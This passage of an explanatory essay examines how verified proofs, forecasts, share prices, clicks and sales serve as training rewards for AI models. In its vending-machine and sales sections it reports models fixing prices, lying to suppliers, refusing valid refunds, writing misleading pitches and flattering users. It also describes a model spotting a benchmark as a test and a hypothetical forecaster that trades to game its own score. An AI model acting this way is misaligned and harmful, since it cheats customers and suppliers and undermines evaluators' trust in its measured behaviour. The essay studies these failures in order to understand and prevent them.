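Huang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and evaluated them on 232 programs from programming contests. With eight tries per program, the largest model produced a specification that verified for 11.2% of the programs before reinforcement learning and 16.8% after. The share of wrong outputs that the specifications rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. In a test with a smaller model, removing the reward for verification raised the share of wrong outputs rejected but lowered the share of specifications that verified.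 This is expected, because a specification that rejects every output, including the right one, would score perfectly on the tests of wrong outputs.

SpecRL also assumes that the existing program is correct. ChatGPT's faulty program for finding common elements returned 8, 1, 6 when it should have returned 1, 6, 8. If SpecRL built its tests from that program, it could treat the correct output as wrong and reward a specification for rejecting it. A person still has to decide what the code is meant to do, because running it doesn't show what its author intended.

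### A verified compression library

Lean-zip, the compression library that de Moura described in March, shows how much can be proved about practical software. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison built it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April. Its main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. In a later version, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the user chooses the size limit.

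On its own, this theorem has the same weakness as the first sorting specification, because two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format and, according to Lean, passed the test suite.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A Claude agent did the fuzzing, and the author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

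One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorems covered. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct, but fuzzing could find the bug because it ran the compiled program, including the runtime.

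## Forecasts and share prices as outcomes

Forecasts are checked against what actually happens, whereas software is checked against tests and specifications that people write and can get wrong. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, the forecast is scored against the vote count, regardless of what anyone thinks of the model's reasoning. Deciding whether an event happened can still require judgment. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a second language model decide this from later news reports and discarded unclear cases.

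Events are a slow and noisy training signal, though. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a bad forecast can score better than a good one. More attempts at the same question don't reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

*FutureWorld* (2026) deals with the delay by storing a model's attempts, then filling in the rewards and updating the model once the events resolve. Most researchers instead ask the model about past events and show it only what was known before a cutoff date.

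### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the scores for an event with a true chance of 70%, next to a reward that only asks whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%:

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average Brier score | Average right-or-wrong reward |
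|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The honest forecast has the best average Brier score, while the right-or-wrong reward is the same for all four. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecast can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating anything other than *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

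Honest forecasts score better only on average. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% outscores one who says 70% whenever it happens. The honest forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.01 per question, and it would take about 320 such questions for that gap to reach statistical significance.

A Brier score also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, warns that a low score does not show how much a model knows about each question. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

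### Paying for honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing on ordinary questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, addressed this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and states its confidence *q*, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier term:

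*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues proved that a model can't exploit this by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence to avoid any penalty. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*², so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The proof fails for the log score, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

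Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share that were correct. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets:

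| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy, and it improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, where the plain reward had made it worse. But a model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21, so the trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly.

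### How GRPO distorts a proper score

A proper scoring rule can lose its effect inside the training method. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group of eight attempts produces four forecasts of 80% and four of 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score 0.03 better than the 80% forecasts. If it doesn't, they score 0.17 worse. The 90% forecasts therefore score 0.01 worse on average, as they should.

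But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which differs between the two outcomes. When the group is split evenly between two forecasts, this division turns any gap in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% forecasts therefore get +1 in the 80% of cases where the event happens and −1 in the other 20%, for an average of +0.6. Training pushes the model toward 90%, and the same arithmetic then favors even higher forecasts.

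Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when they trained a small model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO, but at most 0.04 with PPO or with GRPO without the division. Accuracy hardly differed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another. Both results are strong reasons to drop the division when training models to forecast, though it may still be useful for mathematics.

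Even without the division, the choice of proper scoring rule affects the result. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same 7,076 questions with five different rules. The Brier score on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 before training to between 0.165 and 0.173 after. Since 28.5% of the events happened, predicting 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score, while the log reward gave the lowest calibration error. The differences between the best rules are small, and most rules had only one training run.

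### Training on prediction markets

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later added about 100,000 generated ones. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and saw each only once because it began to memorize the outcomes on a second pass.

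Standard GRPO produced the expected overconfidence, with 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers mixed English with Chinese or became gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both. Their best results came from using ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing, and combining seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, this system had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

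Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting. The model bought one share of "yes" when its forecast was above the market price and one share of "no" when it was below, paying an extra cent each time for costs. It made $52 on $433 of bets, a 12% return. Almost all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

A forecaster less accurate than the market can still make money from it, because the profit depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. If the market says 50%, the true chance is 60% and the model says 90%, the model's Brier score is worse than the market's, yet a share bought for 51 cents is worth 60 cents on average. The simulated profits are still open to doubt, because no real buyer or seller had to accept the trades. Even the untrained model made a profit, which could mean that some of the quoted prices were out of date.

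Later work has improved the forecasts and the way models gather evidence. *Future-as-Label* generated questions automatically from news and trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of them. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, better than the 0.211 of a model seven times as large that did not have this training. Ye and colleagues had their model search for evidence and forecast each event on several dates, so that 1,028 events supplied 3,965 scored forecasts. These provide less information than forecasts of 3,965 separate events would, because all forecasts of one event are scored against the same outcome.

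In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also trained a model to do its own searches. It scored 0.254 on 265 Polymarket questions, where lower is better, and cost about 5% as much as Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model that scored 0.256. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189. When the researchers let the models see the market price, the models' scores moved close to the market's, but none reliably beat it.

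### Look-ahead leakage

These results mean little if a model has already seen the outcome it is supposed to predict. This problem is called look-ahead leakage, and the knowledge can come from training data or from tools. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much a model can remember of past outcomes by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the real ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

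Leakage can also come from the dates on the evidence. If a company announces good results at 16:05, after the market closed at 16:00, a simulation that matches news to prices by calendar date lets the model buy at that day's closing price, before the news was out. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline became available only after its publication time and the trade was made at the next opening price.

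Search tools can also leak answers. To prevent this, Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages dated after the cutoff, and had another model look for anything that gave away the result. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen before the end of next year and has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their 2025 test to questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed when they collected the data.

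The simplest way to keep a model from relying on remembered events is to use events later than its training data, but this leaves little history to work with. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead hid company names and dates in *From Knowing to Doing*, a study led from Tsinghua University and the company StepFun. When names were visible and only prices were supplied, a model justified its purchases by calling one company a "liquor leader," and it cited another stock's jump on a particular day, which the data did not show. When names and dates were hidden, it discussed only the numbers.

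Leakage inflates a score in an evaluation, but it does more harm in training, because the model gets a reward for every outcome it remembers and learns to recall instead of forecast. This makes the third premise of the ground-truth argument false, that only work with the intended property can get a good verdict.

### Training a model to forecast stocks

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, separated their training and test tasks by date. The 3,807 training tasks use decision dates from February 2011 to December 2023, and the last outcome falls on December 29, 2023. The 396 test tasks run from May 2025 to June 2026, with outcomes known by the end of September. In each task, the model can use 11 tools to look up prices, indicators and news about a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, before it forecasts the stock's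 return over 1 to 126 trading days.

A forecast *p* of a return *y* scores zero if it has the wrong sign or is zero. Otherwise, the score is:

*s* = 2 × min(|*p*|, |*y*|) / (|*p*| + |*y*|)

Guo and colleagues report scores multiplied by 100. If a stock rises 5%, a forecast of +3% earns 75 points, a forecast of +0.5% earns 18, and a forecast of −1% earns nothing.

Training started with supervised examples. A teacher model was given the outcome, much like the hints in STaR, and wrote investigations leading to the right forecast. The researchers removed investigations that used future information or contained bad reasoning, leaving 3,631 of 4,420. They then used reinforcement learning, with the same score as the reward. Investigations often contained more text than the model could hold, so it learned to replace chosen parts of its history with summaries.

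| Model | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | 27.4 | 46.3 | 54.7 |

A momentum rule, which bets that recent price trends will continue, scored 42.0, and the best of three leading models, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4. The method used PPO with a value model. When the researchers used GRPO instead, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score only from 40.7 to 41.4. Spreading credit across the steps of a long attempt seems to have mattered a great deal.

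The three leading models lost roughly 15 to 45 points between the first test period and the last, while the momentum rule held steady. This looks like look-ahead leakage, because all three models came out between June and August 2026 and their training data could include news from much of the test. The trained models started from Qwen3, which came out two days before the first test date, and lost only 2 to 3 points.

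The headline scores have a larger problem, which is that the researchers used the outcomes to choose the tasks. They kept a task only if the evidence available at the time pointed toward what then happened. A stock with good news that fell anyway would drop out. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidates survived, and Guo and colleagues also reported scores on the full set:

| System | 130 selected tasks | All 412 tasks |
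|---|---|---|
| Trained, 30 billion | 54.23 | 35.17 |
| Trained, 8 billion | 46.52 | 25.91 |
| Momentum rule | 42.48 | 28.33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.09 | 19.27 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 26.55 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.17 | 25.25 |

The larger model still leads, but the smaller one does worse than the momentum rule. The right-hand column is the relevant one because an investor can't know in advance which tasks will pass the screen.

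Even that column is hard to interpret, because the score favors forecasts of large moves. Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%. The average return is zero, but a forecast of zero scores nothing. A forecast of +5% gets full marks half the time, so it averages 0.5, while a forecast of +1% averages only 0.17. Squared error would reverse this ranking, with zero best and +5% worst. A forecaster that knew the size of every move but guessed the direction at random would also average 0.5, or 50 points, well above any system's score on the full set.

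The untrained models' typical forecast was only 14% to 44% as large as the actual move. Guo and colleagues describe this as a weakness, but small forecasts are sensible when the direction is uncertain. Training raised the ratio to 79% for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one, and the researchers attribute 84.5% and 79.0% of the gains, respectively, to better-sized forecasts. Training did more than multiply every forecast by a constant. Enlarging the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts by the best fixed factor raised its score only to 31.6, and training raised that model's accuracy on direction from 65.1% to 72.1%. That accuracy is for the selected tasks, and the researchers did not test whether the forecasts would make money after trading costs.

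### Luck and skill in trading

Profit would avoid the problem of an odd score, but using it to separate skill from luck takes a long time. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. After *T* years, the average excess return is about Sharpe × √*T* standard errors above zero, and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs (1.96/0.5)², or about 15 years, and one with a ratio of 1 needs almost four.

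Live contests are far shorter. In Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests, each model starting every contest with $10,000. Business Standard reports that the models together lost about a third of the money and that 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Over two weeks, a result would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10 to be statistically significant. The models also behaved very differently under identical instructions. In one contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

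When AI models compete in a trading arena, a profit by the winner is weak evidence of skill. If each of eight models had an independent, even chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 99.6% of the time. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such arenas and found a profitable model in every one, but the median model made money in only two. Losses are a little more informative, because frequent trading costs money whether or not the forecasts are good.

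A longer simulation reduces the role of luck but not the effect of a rising market. Zhu and colleagues ran ten models on 300 large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five beat the index, which gained 37%. The researchers split each return into what came from the market as a whole, what came from broad styles such as favoring volatile stocks or recent winners, and a remainder they attribute to picking individual stocks. The remainder was negative for nine of the ten models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 at +0.2 points, which is effectively zero. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest total return, 85%, but its stock picking contributed −0.7 points. Choosing the right style at the right time could also be a skill, but a little over two years is too short to show it.

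Wang's study, from November 2026, covers a rising market, a falling one and the crash of 2020. None of its 91 runs had a significant alpha, the return left after removing market and style effects. One year of trading can't rule out a small amount of skill, because a run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all the runs, which is a stronger test, was −2.3% a year. The agents' 9,101 trades did about as well as randomly chosen stocks from the same industry on the same day. Removing the news headlines made no clear difference to the agents' returns.

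Luck also affects comparisons between models. Two runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A developer who rewarded a model for one run's profit would mostly be rewarding chance and market exposure.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models, and neither study trained its agents on trading results, so stronger or specially trained systems may do better. Such systems might also exist without appearing in public evidence. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone with a working trading model will keep quiet about it.

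### A forecaster that moves the price

*Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model. This holds for past events, which nothing the model does in training can change, but it may not hold for a model that also trades.

A model rewarded for forecasting whether a stock will close higher today could improve its score by buying the stock, if it also controlled a large fund. In Wang's simulation, an order costs extra in proportion to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading. By the same rule, buying a quarter of a normal day's volume in a stock that typically moves 2% a day would push the price up by about 1%. If the model believes the stock has a 55% chance of rising and forecasts 55%, its expected Brier score is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. If it buys enough just before the close to raise the chance to 95%, and forecasts 95%,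 its expected score improves to about 0.05.

Both forecasts are honest, as a proper scoring rule is meant to ensure. But the rule also gives honest forecasts a higher expected score when the outcome is more certain, and the model can make it more certain by trading. A trader seeking profit would have less reason to do this, because selling the shares would push the price back down. A model rewarded only for its forecasts does not have to sell. The exchange would record the closing price correctly, and the model would earn a nearly perfect score without knowing anything about the company.

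## Sales, clicks and profit as outcomes

A till or a website logs every sale, so nobody has to judge whether it happened, just as with a closing share price. Sellers can also show different customers different versions of the same page on the same day, which gives them an advantage over stock forecasters, who cannot rerun last year's market.

### Comparing versions on customers

A company can turn customer behavior into a reward by showing each visitor a randomly chosen version of an advertisement, price or product page and recording who buys. The reward for each version is the share of its visitors who buy. Without random assignment, one version might do better only because it ran in December or reached richer customers.

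When few people buy, chance can easily hide a real difference. Suppose 2.0% of visitors buy from an old page and 2.2% from a new one. With 1,000 visitors each, the expected sales are 20 and 22, and the old page would sell at least as much as the new one about 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide. The number of people each version needs is therefore:

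*n* = 2.8² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.022 × 0.978) / 0.002² ≈ 80,600

At this precision, scoring one group of 16 versions would take 1.3 million customers, and scoring the 512 attempts in a single R1-Zero update would take 41 million. To reduce that number, a developer can accept noisier rewards, since errors partly cancel over many updates, or train a reward model on past customer behavior and use it to score new attempts.

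### An advertising model trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built AdLlama, which suggests new versions of advertisers' text on Facebook, from a 7-billion-parameter model. Many advertisers had already written several texts for the same ad without changing the image, title or target audience. The researchers made about 7 million pairs from these texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair got more clicks per view. They then used PPO to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

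The reward model picked the right text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the data probably accounts for some of its errors. Each text had at least 2,000 views, but with exactly 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% would beat one with 3.1% only about 64% of the time. The comparisons were also not strictly randomized, because Facebook's software looks for the best-performing text while it is still showing the texts, and it may have shown the two in a pair to different people.

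In the live test, which ran for ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so part of the gain may come from giving Facebook's software more texts to choose from.

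Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are rarer and therefore a much noisier signal. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, detecting a 6.7% improvement takes about 110,000 views per version using clicks and nearly 6 million using purchases. But a text can attract clicks by promising something the product doesn't offer, and training on clicks would reward a model for writing it.

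As often happens with reward models, AdLlama's reward score kept rising during training even after its text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers used a second reward model and a small set of human ratings to choose among the saved versions of the model.

### Shops with real customers

An AI agent that runs a whole shop has to choose stock, set prices and deal with customers, and all of this affects its profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the results of a 2025 trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were real, but they were Anthropic employees, and Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

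The shop lost money. Its biggest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. Claude quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, announced that it would stop, and was offering them again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic thought that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree, and suggested that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions.

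The second phase still used no such training. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. This agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credit. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

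Anthropic made so many changes at once that the profit figures can't show which one helped. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were a harder test. An agent in their office with $1,000 ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

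Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in company offices by the time it published its *Safety Report August 2025*. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Fortune, 2026). This is his opinion, and his company runs the machine. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, Andon Labs found vending machines too easy for current models and signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco for an AI to run.

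Models have done much worse when they had to find their own customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, they invent businesses and sell to the public, so they have to attract strangers without the daily foot traffic of an office vending machine. On December 5, 2026, the site showed 15 businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programs. All 15 had lost money, with a combined 12 sales and $2,742 in losses. Twelve sales are too few to rank the models.

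### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a vending machine business, with no real customers or money. Each model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. Sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather. Each model is told that only its final bank balance counts.

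Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's average over five runs, so the $969 gap could be due to chance. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times the best score, though that figure does not come from people taking the test.

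The Vending-Bench balance leaves out the cost of running the model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's balance averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra's. But a simulated year cost $104 to run with Sol and $810 with Astra, so subtracting those costs reduces Astra's lead to $381.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, and identified the task as a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a reference price, a basic level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible setup and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and its weak bargaining led it to pay 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. A model that treats its surroundings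 as a test might run a real shop quite differently.

### Two sellers with equal revenue

Suppose two sellers each sell 1,000 phone cases at $20 this year. The first describes the case accurately. The second falsely calls it waterproof, and the buyers don't find out until next year. Both sellers have $20,000 in revenue this year, so a reward based on that revenue would be the same for both.

If the false claim brings in even one extra sale, training favors it. As with forecasts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a tiny gap in revenue into a strong push toward the false claim. The sales record is accurate, since 1,000 people did buy from each seller, and it measures a real skill, persuading people to buy. But if the designer wants customers to get what they were promised, the second premise of the ground-truth argument, that the checked property is the one wanted, fails.

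El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on sales makes models more deceptive. Two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different customers and chose between the pitches. One training method imitated the winning pitches, much as STaR imitates correct answers, and the other also taught the model to predict the customers' reasons. GPT-4o then checked pitches for 1,024 other products against the product descriptions:

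| Model | Training | Preferred to the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.60% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check the claim. Misrepresentation increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

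The effect on sales pitches is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by a larger percentage while its sales barely changed, so the false claims don't seem to have brought in many sales.

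The same experiment produced larger changes in social media posts. When El and Zou trained Qwen for engagement, the share of its posts with false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. They also checked the sales results with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated customers' 55.9%, so the training also made the pitches more persuasive to people.

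### Price-fixing and other misconduct

Sellers can also make more money without serving customers better by agreeing to keep prices high. In Vending-Bench Arena, also a simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus matched Sol's price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for doing so.

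Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. Futurism reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had helped raise the price of bottled water to $3. When a price agreement holds, every seller's balance grows because customers pay more for the same bottle.

Models don't need to behave badly to score well, though. The table gives each model's average balance when it ran a machine alone, with the conduct reported from the solo and Arena tests:

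| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers and ignored valid refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

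In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous supplier's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Someone who saw only the balances would not notice any of this. But Andon Labs was testing finished models, so the results don't show that training on profit caused the misconduct. The models in the summer games also knew that they were in a simulation. The researchers acknowledged that the benchmark is useful more for individual observations than for firmly ranking which models to trust.

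### The flattering GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a sale, because people give it before they know how the advice will turn out. This can mislead a developer. For example, ChatGPT's April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o was trained partly on such ratings, and the updated model flattered users.

Before the full release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measured results looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The live comparison missed the flattery because users who enjoy being flattered will rate the flattering version higher.

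### Counting refunds, repeat purchases and fines

A company can also subtract later refunds and fines from revenue and add repeat purchases. If 300 of the misled phone-case buyers get their money back, the second seller's revenue falls to $14,000, and training would favor the honest pitch. But the company has to wait a year to calculate that reward, and by then it may well have replaced the model.

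The seller also has some control over the number of refunds. *Vending-Bench 2* already takes refunds out of the balance, which gives a model a reason to refuse them, as Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 often did. Counting refund requests instead of refunds paid would help, but it would miss customers who never discover the false claim or don't bother to complain about $20. Refunds can also rise without more customers being cheated. They tripled in the second phase of Project Vend because the AI chief executive was lenient.

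Repeat purchases provide little information about products that people buy only once. They can also make price-fixing look like good service, because customers keep coming back to a machine if all the machines nearby charge the same price.

Fines depend on somebody catching the seller. El and Zou note that a claim like the one about silicone could break American consumer protection law. But if a false claim earns an extra $10,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, it still adds $5,000 to profit on average. If all eight attempts in a group make the claim, there is a 43% chance that none is fined. A developer could make the penalty in the reward much larger than the legal fine, but would still have to detect the false claims.

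Some violations would probably never be discovered. During Project Vend, an employee asked the shop to agree on a price for onions to be bought in January. Claude and its AI chief executive were ready to sign a draft contract for 400 pounds at $260 when another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Without that warning, the deal would have looked ordinary in the shop's records.

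## Checkers that err, and what the errors do to training

A shop's sales record is nearly always accurate, even when sales are the wrong thing to reward. Many checkers are wrong more often about the property they test, so the first premise of the ground-truth argument fails. Some of these errors only slow training, while others ruin the model.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

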